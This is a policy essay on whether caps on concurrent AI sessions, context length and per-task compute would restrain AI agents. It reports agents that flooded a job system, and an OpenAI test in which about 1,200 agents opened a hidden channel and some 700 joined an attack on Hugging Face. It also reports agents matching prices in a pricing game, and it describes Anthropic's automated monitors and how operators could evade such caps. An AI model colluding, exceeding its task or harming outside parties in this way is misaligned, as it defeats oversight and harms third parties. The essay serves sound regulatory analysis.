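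A cap on simultaneous sessions would not limit what each copy does with ordinary software. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents started background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. A few agents can cause this kind of congestion.

### How many agents run together now

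About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is far too many for people to follow individually; if one person could watch ten agents, the platform would need 3,000 people on duty at all hours. Anthropic relies on automated screening instead. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

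A cap of 1,000 agents would make human supervision more realistic, though still expensive. Whether the cap would make the platform safer depends on how much the automated monitors miss, which cannot be inferred from the number of blocked actions.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the clearest evidence that large numbers of agents can be dangerous. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their computer security skills, intending each to work alone. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to examine the agents' records. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that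 hosts AI models and datasets.

More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of the first message. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which an agent working alone would have had little reason to do. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

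If OpenAI had run its tests 100 at a time, fewer agents would have been available to recruit at any moment. But messages stayed on the board after their senders had stopped. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it gave a file of its work so far to a new agent with the same task. Successive groups of 100 could have built on each other's results in the same way, but more slowly. Closing the channel between the agents would have been a more direct remedy than reducing their number.

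### What counts as one session

To a user, a session is usually one conversation or one agent run. That is a poor unit for a cap because one conversation can contain any number of streams. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research feature in which a single question can start several streams. The company's coding tool works similarly. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) explains that a lead agent can now delegate research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. A cap on conversations would count the whole team as one.

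Counting streams solves this problem but creates others. The table shows five ways to have 20 pieces of work in progress, and their counts are very different.

| Arrangement | Open sessions | Streams writing at one instant |
|---|---|---|
| One request, with a lead agent and 19 sub-agents all writing | 1 | 20 |
| Twenty runs taking turns on one fast stream | 20 | 1 |
| Twenty runs paused while they wait for a test or a person | 20 | 0 |
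| Twenty tasks in one context, answered in order | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty unrelated users served in one batch | 20 | 20 |

Paused runs are common because agents spend much of their time waiting. Anthropic's figures imply that each of its 30,000 agents made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. If writing each decision took ten seconds, only about 3,750 agents would be writing at any moment. An operator limited to 3,750 streams could therefore run all 30,000 agents, with short queues. Counting every paused run would prevent this, but it would also count every chat a user left open overnight.

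A reasonable compromise is to count each separate context in which the model has written anything during the past few minutes. This would include the sub-agents, the runs taking turns and most agents waiting for a test, but not abandoned chats. The window cannot be too long, because an hour-long window would count 60 one-minute customer-service conversations, held one after another, as 60 simultaneous sessions.

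The batch in the last row is a matter of engineering, so the rule should count 20 contexts however the provider groups them.

Putting 20 tasks in one context is harder to regulate. An operator could paste 20 customers' letters into a single prompt and ask for 20 replies. This would be slower, because the model writes the replies one after another, but it would still count as one session. Regulators could try to count tasks instead, but they would have to decide whether a letter with three questions is one task or three. Osogami raises the related difficulty of deciding where one run of inference ends, since an agent can store its results for another agent to use later. The file that one OpenAI agent left for its successor is an example. A cap on simultaneous sessions can treat the two agents' work as separate runs, because it only concerns what happens at the same time, but a rule on the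 total work behind a result could not.

### One fast stream or twenty slow ones

A stream that writes 1,000 tokens per second produces as much text as 20 streams writing 50 each. The operator can rotate it among 20 tasks, giving each 50 milliseconds of every second, a method engineers call time-slicing. Each task then advances by 50 tokens per second, and its user would hardly notice the difference from having their own stream. Time-slicing works best when the chips have enough memory to keep the cached results for all 20 tasks, because fetching them again at every turn would waste time.

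A cap on the number of streams running at once restrains an operator less as hardware gets faster. At 50 tokens per second each, 100 streams produce 5,000 tokens per second. At the 750 tokens per second that OpenAI offers for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 100 streams produce 75,000, which would take 1,500 streams at the slower speed. Counting contexts over a few minutes would expose an operator who rotates many contexts through each stream, but the operator could respond by putting several tasks into each context, which a fast stream would finish quickly.

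The fast stream is also more useful than the 20 slow ones it replaces, because it can do all their work and can also speed up work that has to happen in sequence, which they cannot. In the earlier example, ten hours of the project could not be divided. If the model spent all of that time writing, a stream 20 times as fast would finish in half an hour. A cap on concurrency alone would thus give operators a reason to pay for faster streams, which are harder to supervise, so it makes most sense together with a limit on the speed of each stream.

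### Whose streams count together

Any cap on simultaneous sessions (S) needs a rule for whose streams to add up. Counting each stream separately always gives a total of one, so the rule must total them by provider, by customer or by connected system.

The total number of sessions a provider runs at once mostly reflects how popular its service is. If a chatbot has a billion weekly users and spends only one minute a week generating text for each, it runs about 100,000 sessions at once on average, since a week has 10,080 minutes, and more at busy hours. A cap of 1,000 would shut the service down, yet would still be generous for a single agent system. A cap high enough to keep the service running would let one customer run many thousands of agents at once whenever other users left enough sessions free.

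Providers can count each customer's simultaneous sessions fairly easily, and they already limit how fast customers can use their services. OpenAI raised these limits for METR, whose investigators needed AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records in a few days. A cap would therefore need exceptions for some legitimate uses, including investigating accidents caused by too many agents.

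A cap on each account would encourage people to open more accounts. With a limit of ten streams per account, an operator with 100 accounts could run 1,000 streams, and could also spread the work over several providers. The legal limit would have to apply to the person or organisation in control, although finding linked accounts is a separate verification problem. A limit could also wrongly group unrelated streams together. A company that sells a writing assistant may be one customer of the provider but have a million users of its own, and their streams should not count as one swarm.

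Counting connected systems comes closest to measuring the danger in the Hugging Face incident. Under Aguirre's causal graph, a system would include every computation that could have changed a given output. OpenAI's test nominally began as tens of thousands of systems with one agent each. Within days, 1,200 of them had become a single system that nobody had planned and that a count at launch would have missed. Regulators would have to require operators to watch for new connections and to stop or recount the agents when one appeared.

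They would also have to decide what counts as a connection. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, competing agents with no private channel matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. If reading the same public list counted as a connection, most agents on the internet would belong to one system. A narrower test would cover messages, shared files and common instructions on any service that the operator runs or pays for. That test would have included the channel at OpenAI and excluded the price list.

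However, grouping sessions only when they are connected is too narrow. A thousand agents sending fraudulent letters need not exchange any messages, so a cap on connected systems would count them as a thousand separate systems. The best unit is therefore everything that one person or organisation controls, connected or not, together with any outside streams that work with it. Users of a writing assistant would count separately as long as each directs their own work, while a provider's internal agents would count towards the provider's total.

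Under this rule, a cap of 100 would allow every team in the experiments described above and forbid a group of 700. It would also forbid Anthropic's internal platform, which runs 300 times that many sessions, and affect any large firm whose employees each run an agent or two. Regulators could let organisations exceed the cap under a licence that required them to monitor their agents and keep separate groups apart. The cap would then determine who needs a licence, much as the training thresholds determine which models receive scrutiny.

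## What would a cap on context length restrain?

An operator limited to a few sessions can still draw on a great deal of text in each. A cap on context length, L, would limit the amount of text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window, the space that holds the text, to "working memory". Images, tool results and the model's own reasoning also take up space in it.

A long context lets a model work with many details at once. A programmer can load a large codebase and ask what a change would break, and a lawyer can load hundreds of pages of contracts and ask which clauses conflict. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a single request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages. A criminal could use the same ability to search a company's stolen email for someone to impersonate. Agents also need long contexts to keep track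 of their work, because each command and result adds text. After several hours, an agent can see its original instructions and failed attempts only if they are still in the context.

### The key-value cache

In each of a model's attention layers, every token has a *key* and a *value*, both of which are lists of numbers. Before the model writes its next token, the layer compares the latest token with every key to decide how relevant each earlier token is, then adds up the values, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so these are the intermediate results that the system caches. The *key-value cache* takes up memory in proportion to the length of the text:

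cache size ≈ 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × L × S

The factor of 2 covers keys and values, and S is the number of streams. In a model with 80 layers, 1,024 numbers per key and two bytes per number, each token takes about 330 kilobytes. A context of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB, and a million tokens need 330 GB, which is more than four H100 chips can hold.

A cap on L would free some of this memory for other streams. The space for one context of a million tokens would hold ten of 100,000. The system also has to read the cache for every new token. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues derive in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) that a chip's total output is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the texts when a model writes at length. A cap on context length without a cap on concurrency would therefore make it cheaper to run many copies.

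### Context lengths in 2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a context window of a million tokens in February 2024. Since March 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered windows of that size, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Meta claims 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but aicentral's *The million token models* reports that independent tests suggest its recall worsens beyond 1 million.

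Models with the same context window can differ greatly in how well they use it. In the MRCR v2 test, a model must reproduce specific passages from a long text. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, collected scores for texts approaching a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent, but the newer Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2. A cap of 200,000 tokens would have removed much more useful capacity from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.7, although both could accept a million.

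### The case for a cap

A cap on context length is a single number that a provider can check for each request. Anthropic reports token usage with every response and lets customers count a request's tokens before sending it. Cached input counts towards the context window, so a cap, unlike a speed limit, would not need a special rule for cached tokens. Some providers already charge more for long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, and Willison (2026) noted a price increase at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

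The amount of text a context cap allows would depend on the tokenizer, as it would with a cap on token rate, but regulators could adjust for that. *Claude Context Window*, a vendor's guide, estimates that a million tokens hold about 750,000 words with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 555,000 with Opus 4.8.

The cap might also make long tasks easier to supervise. An agent limited to 50,000 tokens would have to stop when its window was full and write a note for the next run. At ten tokens per second, a supervisor would need 83 minutes to read the full window but less than two minutes to read a 1,000-token note. The supervisor could check the note against the original goal before letting the work continue. But the cap would not require anyone to read the note, and software could pass it to the next run immediately.

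### Summarising and restarting

Automatic handovers are already common. Anthropic recommends managing long conversations and agents' work mainly through *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary. The Markovian Thinker experiment shows that a small context window can be enough for some kinds of long reasoning.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems in chunks. The model first wrote up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The system then deleted everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model wrote up to 4,000 more. With five chunks, it could write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens in total. On three sets of competition problems, it scored higher than the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without deleting anything. A model limited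 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning scored 5.5 per cent lower than the chunked model, so the extra reasoning helped even though the chunked model never saw all of it at once.

The chunked model also kept improving when it could reason for longer than it had in training. It solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens, more than 17 times the length of a chunk. After further training with a budget of 96,000 tokens, it solved 49 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using an average of 36,000 tokens.

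Larger models could work this way without special training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B kept most of their usual accuracy. Chunks of 8,000 worked less well, and the smaller models tested with chunks of 2,000 rarely finished their answers. On large crosswords, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 both did worse than with a full context, because the system deleted words they had already found.

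Chunking adds some computation because the model has to process the retained tokens again. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took more FLOP than ordinary reasoning up to about 30,000 tokens. Beyond that, it saved more computation on attention than it added, and at a million tokens it used one-seventeenth as many FLOP. A cap could therefore push operators towards a method that makes very long reasoning take less computation.

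Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, trained a model to choose when to stop and write a summary. Its initial training examples had reasoning segments of about 6,000 tokens and summaries of up to 1,000. The model scored 50.9 per cent on AIME 2024, against 38.8 per cent for a version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in one continuous text. On AIME 2025 they scored 35.8 and 31.0 per cent. On the 2024 problems, the summarising model wrote 28 per cent more tokens but took 41 per cent less time, because each context stayed short. Longer segments, which need a larger context window, still tended to give better results.

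These tasks suit a small window, because a competition problem is usually short and a few intermediate results may be enough to continue. Even so, a cap of 8,000 tokens would be too low for most current services. Epoch AI's example of ordinary use takes 9,000 tokens in all. A cap high enough for ordinary use would leave more than enough room for this kind of reasoning.

The summaries may also be less useful to a supervisor than they look. Yan and colleagues argue that explicit summaries are easier to analyse and regulate than fragments of raw reasoning. But when they replaced the trained model's summaries with another model's, its AIME 2024 score fell from 50.9 to 48.4 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, the same replacement had raised the score. The model had apparently learned to write summaries that suited its own later reasoning, which may not be the ones that best inform a human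 reader. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that a small window might also encourage a model to pack broader ideas into fewer tokens. If so, a strict cap could make an agent's notes harder to read.

### Keeping text outside the window

Summaries leave out details that may matter later. An operator can avoid this by storing the full text in a file or database and letting the model load the parts it needs. The model can look for passages with a search tool, or write a program that goes through the file.

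*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores the text as a variable in a Python program. The main model initially sees only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. It then writes code that divides the text, sends each part to another model and saves the answers in new variables. A short loop can make thousands of these calls, so the main model never needs the whole text in its context window.

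The researchers tested several methods with GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens. The first task had 150 questions, each requiring facts from several documents in a collection of 1,000. In the second, the model had to classify nearly every entry in a dataset and combine the results. In the third, it had to find pairs of entries that met a condition.

| Method | Facts across documents (6–11 million tokens) | Classifying entries (131,000 tokens) | Finding pairs (32,000 tokens) |
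|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with a search tool | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Scores are out of 100. The documents for the first task were up to 40 times as long as GPT-5's context window, so the model could not process them directly. A coding agent that could open them as a file still answered 94 per cent of the questions, slightly more than the recursive system. Ordinary file access can therefore largely make up for a limited window when the task is to find facts.

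Finding pairs was much harder, although the whole text fitted easily into the context window. Summaries didn't help because almost any entry might belong to a pair. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, so a stronger model might have done better. Recursive calls raised the score from almost zero to 58, and three levels of calls raised it to 76.

The recursive system spent an average of $0.99 on each question about the documents, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that the researchers estimated it would cost to have the cheaper GPT-5-mini read everything. On the classification task, the recursive system raised the average cost from $0.14 to $0.43, and some runs cost far more than others.

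A smaller window would limit how many steps the main model could take, but not how much text the system could cover. If each step adds 500 tokens to a window of 8,000, the main model has at most 16 steps, but each step can start any number of calls, and those calls can start others. If every call can combine 16 answers of 500 tokens, three levels of calls can cover 16 × 16 × 8,000, or about 2 million tokens, in 273 calls. The experiment doesn't show how accurate such a system would be, because the models it used had far larger windows. Errors at the lowest level could easily spread upwards.

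Wang (2026) found in *Think, But Don't Overthink* that recursion could also make results worse. He tested two newer models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, running each condition once on 20 examples. On a simple search for a hidden phrase, both models scored 100 per cent without recursion, but with one level of recursive calls DeepSeek fell to 85 and Kimi to 90. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89 with one level and 344 with two. On the classification task, Kimi fell from 86.6 to 60.0 per cent. DeepSeek rose from 0 to 42.1 per cent, but its zero was only due to answering in the wrong format.

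Wang's results are a reason not to use recursion when the model can handle the text directly. Under a cap, the operator could no longer handle longer texts directly. The comparison suggests that the work would then take more time and computation and contain more mistakes, depending on the task.

Developers are also building recursion into models. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model can pause its current context and open a new one for part of the problem, and only the answer returns to the original context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such systems in general terms. The system accumulates a sequence of text, x, and a function Π selects the part, Π(x), that the model sees at each step. Summaries, search and recursive calls are different choices of Π. A cap on context length limits the size of Π(x) but not the size of x.

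### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some models do not need a cache that grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba keep a memory of fixed size and update it with every token:

new state = f(old state, new token)

A stream from such a model can run indefinitely without using more memory. Its context length could be defined as the number of tokens processed since the state was last empty, but the model may have lost most of the information in them. Regulators could instead test how far back the model can recall information, but the result would depend on what the test asked it to recall.

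Models with *sliding-window attention* cause a similar problem. Each layer reaches back only a fixed distance, but information can travel further as it passes through successive layers. With 40 layers and a window of 4,000 tokens, a detail from up to 160,000 tokens earlier could still affect the next word, so the window size would greatly understate the model's reach.

Regulators could limit memory in bytes, which would cover both caches and fixed-size memories. But engineers can compress a cache by using fewer bits for each number. Going from 16 bits to 4 would fit four times as many tokens into the same space, and Aghajohari and colleagues cite methods that go below 4 bits while maintaining accuracy. They wrote in 2025 that all leading models still used attention in at least some layers, and argued that their results make fixed-size memories more promising for reasoning. A cap on tokens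 in the window would give developers another reason to adopt such memories.

### Limiting everything the system stores

A broader rule could limit all the information a system keeps from one call to the next, including summaries, files, database entries and saved caches. It would have to be very strict to stop the kind of reasoning in the Markovian Thinker experiment. When Aghajohari and colleagues cut the text carried over between 8,000-token chunks from 7,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy barely changed for models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 30B did worse on mathematics and programming, so the limit would restrain some models much more than others.

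Even a generous limit would be tiny for ordinary software. A million tokens of English is three or four megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. An email assistant needs access to years of messages, and a customer-service system needs records of earlier calls. A coding agent has to save the program it is writing, which also serves as a memory of what it has done. If programs or email were exempt, an agent could keep notes in code comments or email drafts.

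A narrower rule could cover only text that a model writes for later calls to read, such as summaries and to-do lists, and leave out a customer's existing documents. It would restrict recursive calls on a large document only by limiting the intermediate answers. Regulators would also have to decide whether a report written for a client becomes memory when the agent reopens it the next day. The agents in the OpenAI incident stored their messages on a service that nobody had set up as a memory, so a list of approved places for notes would not be enough unless the operator also blocked other places.

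Operators could instead log everything passed between calls and have people or automated monitors inspect it. This would provide the checkpoints that make a context cap attractive, without forcing models to work in small context windows. But an operator could still extend a task for as long as it could pay for more calls.

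## What would a compute budget for each task restrain?

A task budget limits the total computation an operator can use for one piece of work, while a rate limits only how much it can use each second. An agent held to 10 output tokens per second, about reading speed, can still write 26 million tokens in a month if it runs continuously. A budget of 10 million output tokens would stop it sooner, but the operator could use those tokens at any speed. One stream writing 50 tokens per second would take 56 hours to use the budget, and 100 streams writing 750 tokens per second each would take just over two minutes.

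Two runs from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, show that a rate limit and a task budget can restrain different jobs. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, or about $6 an hour. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, or about $18 an hour. A limit of $10 an hour would have slowed only the shorter run, while a budget of $1,000 per task would have stopped only the longer one.

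The main reason to limit compute per task is that operators can concentrate computation on a few problems. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on everything else. A cap on a data centre's FLOP/s doesn't prevent this, because the operator can give one problem a large share of the machines or wait longer. A task budget prevents it directly. But it doesn't limit dangers that depend on volume, such as a million fraudulent letters, because each letter is a separate small task.

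### Tokens, FLOP, money or time

Researchers who test AI agents usually set budgets in tokens and count input as well as output, so the total can be much larger than the context. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its context at each step and sends the whole context back to the model. After 130 steps the context holds 130,000 tokens, but the model has received 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 130), or about 8.5 million. Most of that is repeated text, which is cheap to process. This probably helps explain why runs in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cost only about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens.

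Like a cap on token rate, a token budget allows more work as models need fewer tokens per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared models released between April 2025 and April 2026. On four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. The other two, on advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, showed no clear change.

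A budget in FLOP doesn't depend on prices or on how a model divides text into tokens. Repeated input would use little of the budget, because cached text needs little new arithmetic. But a fixed FLOP budget allows more work as methods improve, just as a cap on FLOP/s does. FLOP are also harder to count than tokens, and Osogami doubts that they capture the effective amount of computation behind an agent's decision.

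Customers already watch what they spend, but how much a budget in money buys depends on prices. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models $300 for each of 68 mathematical conjectures. OpenAI had not yet published prices for one of the models, GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers' software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. A price cut would also loosen a legal budget, since halving the price doubles what a fixed sum buys. A company that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price. Regulators could publish reference prices, but a budget in money would then just be a token count that gives output more weight than cached input.

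Elapsed time is the easiest limit to understand and the loosest. In 72 hours, one stream can write 14 million tokens at 54 tokens per second, the estimated speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service, or 194 million at 750 tokens per second, the speed of its fastest service. The operator can also run any number of streams at once. Adamczewski and Bloom set a 72-hour limit alongside the $300 limit, but it made no difference to Astra. Its successful attempts cost roughly $15 an hour, so it would have reached $300 long before 72 hours, which would have cost about $1,100.

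### How much a larger budget buys

The 68 conjectures came from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In the main test, each model had one attempt per conjecture. Astra resolved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The cheapest solutions to the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405 and $617, so a ceiling of $300 would have cut off every recorded solution to those three. With a ceiling of $700, Astra could still have resolved all five. Much of the extra spending went on 172 failed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures.

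These results don't isolate the effect of the budget. The researchers also varied the agent's setup and tried some conjectures more often than others, and Astra resolved two of the three additional conjectures in only one of three attempts. More tries at $300 might have resolved some of them too. The models also had to spend part of their budget writing Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean. A user who would accept an ordinary proof might need a smaller budget.

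A different model can also change the result quickly. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Failure at $300 in August was therefore weak evidence of what another system could do two months later.

In tests of computer security skills, success rises more smoothly with budget. When AISI raised the token budget on its private tasks, each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 per cent of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were small and that it could not separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

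Longer tasks need larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tests models on security tasks and measures each model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon follows a power law between those two points, halving the budget shortens it by a little over a third. One exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

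A token budget would therefore roughly cap the length of task that an agent can complete. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. But on the curves it fitted to the same data, a 40-hour week of human work takes at most about 40 times as many tokens as an hour, which doesn't fit a jump from millions to billions. AISI's token estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

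Newer models also gain more from a large budget. AISI found that horizons on its security tasks grew about 60 per cent faster over the past year with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A tight budget would therefore hold back each new generation more than the last, though horizons were still doubling every few months at 2.5 million tokens.

In other fields, the benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with larger budgets than testers normally use. The gains below are averages over the six models.

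| Benchmark | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
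| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Among the benchmarks with small gains, returns had clearly flattened only on HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. On SWE-Bench Pro the budget nearly doubled, and the pattern differed between models. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

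The scoring favoured large budgets. On four of the benchmarks, a run counted as a success if any answer was right, and a model could submit up to 999 answers, so more tokens also allowed more guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points without it. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

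Even with large budgets, every model failed the most complex programs in MirrorCode, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

### Trying again

In these experiments, the researchers defined the task and set how many attempts the agent had. A company under a legal budget would make both decisions itself, and might start the same task again.

The effect of restarting depends on how much the cost of success varies. Irregular, a company that ran similar security tests with AISI, uses a measure called cost per success:

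cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Astra resolved Erdős conjecture number 74 in all six of its attempts, which cost $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271, an average of $159. With a budget of $100 per attempt, two attempts would have succeeded and four would have failed after spending $100 each. The total would have been $531, or about $266 per success. The budget would therefore have made the solution two-thirds more expensive without preventing it, assuming that Astra would have worked the same way under a smaller budget.

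Astra spent at least $405 on conjecture number 1, so restarting from nothing with $100 would probably not have worked. The operator would have to save the agent's progress and give it to the next attempt.

### Dividing one project into 100 tasks

Suppose the law allows 10 million tokens per task, and a company wants a program that would take a billion tokens to write. The company divides the program into 100 components and orders each as a separate task. Each task saves its code and a 2,000-token description. One more task reads the 200,000 tokens of descriptions, writes the code that connects the components and tests the result. All 101 tasks are within the budget, but the company has used about 100 times the per-task limit on a single program.

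The method also works for some jobs that don't divide into components, because an agent can pass a summary of its work to a new task, as it can under a context cap. The software that McFadyen and colleagues used already produced one whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. If the new task could also use the same files, the agent would lose nothing by switching tasks.

Aguirre's causal graph would add the tasks' compute together, because a different result from any component could have changed the finished program. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and processes every token afresh, each component takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP and the project takes about 2 × 10^20. A regulator with complete records would see that the company had exceeded the budget.

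However, Aguirre also counts the model's training. If training took 10^26 FLOP, the whole project would add only two millionths to the total, so a task budget based on his graph would have to count inference separately.

Significant human input also removes earlier tokens from the count. Suppose an engineer rewrites part of each component before the final task begins. The count for the finished program then covers only the final task and falls from a billion tokens to 10 million or less. At five minutes per component, the rewriting takes just over eight hours. If the engineer does this for only half the components, about 500 million tokens still count.

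Aguirre's definition doesn't say what counts as significant. Presumably redesigning a component does and correcting a spelling mistake doesn't. But changing one number in a program can alter everything it does, while rewriting a page of comments may alter nothing. An engineer who carefully checked a component and found nothing wrong would not stop the count, but one who made a careless change might. Companies could therefore hire people to make changes instead of checking the work.

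The cut-off still encourages companies to involve a person after every 10 million tokens or so, which may matter more for safety than the total number of tokens. Regulators could pursue this more directly by requiring a qualified person to review the work and sign for it, whether or not the reviewer changed anything.

Aguirre also says that if developers train several models and reject some by human judgment, the rejected ones do not count. If the same rule applied to tasks, a company could make 100 attempts at $300 each, have an employee choose the best and report $300. If a program chose instead, the company would have to report $30,000, because all 100 attempts could have affected the choice. The rule would favour human selection even though the company used the same computation in both cases.

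Regulators could instead add up all the work that one organisation does for the same purpose within, say, 90 days. US law deals with a similar problem in banking. Banks must report large cash deposits, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. But few people have an innocent reason to split a deposit that way, whereas engineers routinely divide programs into components. "The same purpose" could also cover anything from one function to a company's entire product.

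Osogami would replace the budget for a task with a limit on consecutive actions. In the simplest version of his proposal, an agent may take T actions in a row without human involvement once people know that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The limit could then rise gradually as evidence accumulated. Regulators would no longer have to decide where a task ends, but they would have to decide what kind of human involvement ends a sequence. Aguirre's cut-off has the same difficulty. The proposal also would not limit the computation behind each action.

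### Reusing earlier results

An operator can also do much of the work before it declares a task. Astra's solution to conjecture 571 cost $617. Under a $300 budget, an operator might spend $400 exploring the subject as general research, save the most promising ideas and then declare a task for the remaining $217 of work. A budget that started only when the operator declared the task would not count the first $400.

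Counting all earlier work causes the opposite problem. Suppose a company uses a billion tokens to build a library of proofs, and 1,000 later tasks draw on it. Under the causal graph, each task has the full billion in its history, so the counts add up to a trillion tokens for a billion tokens of work. Each task would far exceed a budget of 10 million tokens. Dividing the billion tokens equally would add only a million to each task, but nobody knows at the time of the first task how many others will follow.

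The same choice arises for a provider's cache. If 1,000 users ask questions about a long document that the provider has processed once, regulators could count that processing in full for each user, divide it among them or leave it out. Leaving it out is reasonable if the model only read a published document, but less so if the document is an analysis that an AI system spent days producing.

Osogami points out that material an agent retrieves may have taken a great deal of computation to produce. An agent that reads a web page usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, how many attempts that took or whether a person edited it afterwards. Exempting public material would make the rule workable, but a company could then publish its intermediate results and reuse them without counting the computation that produced them.

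An agent's earlier results can also be used to train its model. Osogami describes systems that find a good plan through long reasoning and then retrain the model to carry it out without planning. Later tasks would need little inference, because the reasoning would have become part of the model. A budget that counted only inference would exclude the retraining. To include it, regulators would have to attribute some of the retraining to the tasks that benefited.

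Epoch AI can avoid most of these problems in its benchmark. Its agents have no internet access and use a collection of papers that ends in 2022. It also checks when each model's training data ends. The latest date it gives for any model it had tested is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Regulators couldn't ask companies to work under such conditions. A fixed budget would therefore let agents do more each year, even if models did not improve, because agents could look up results that they previously had to work out.

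### Budgets that operators already set

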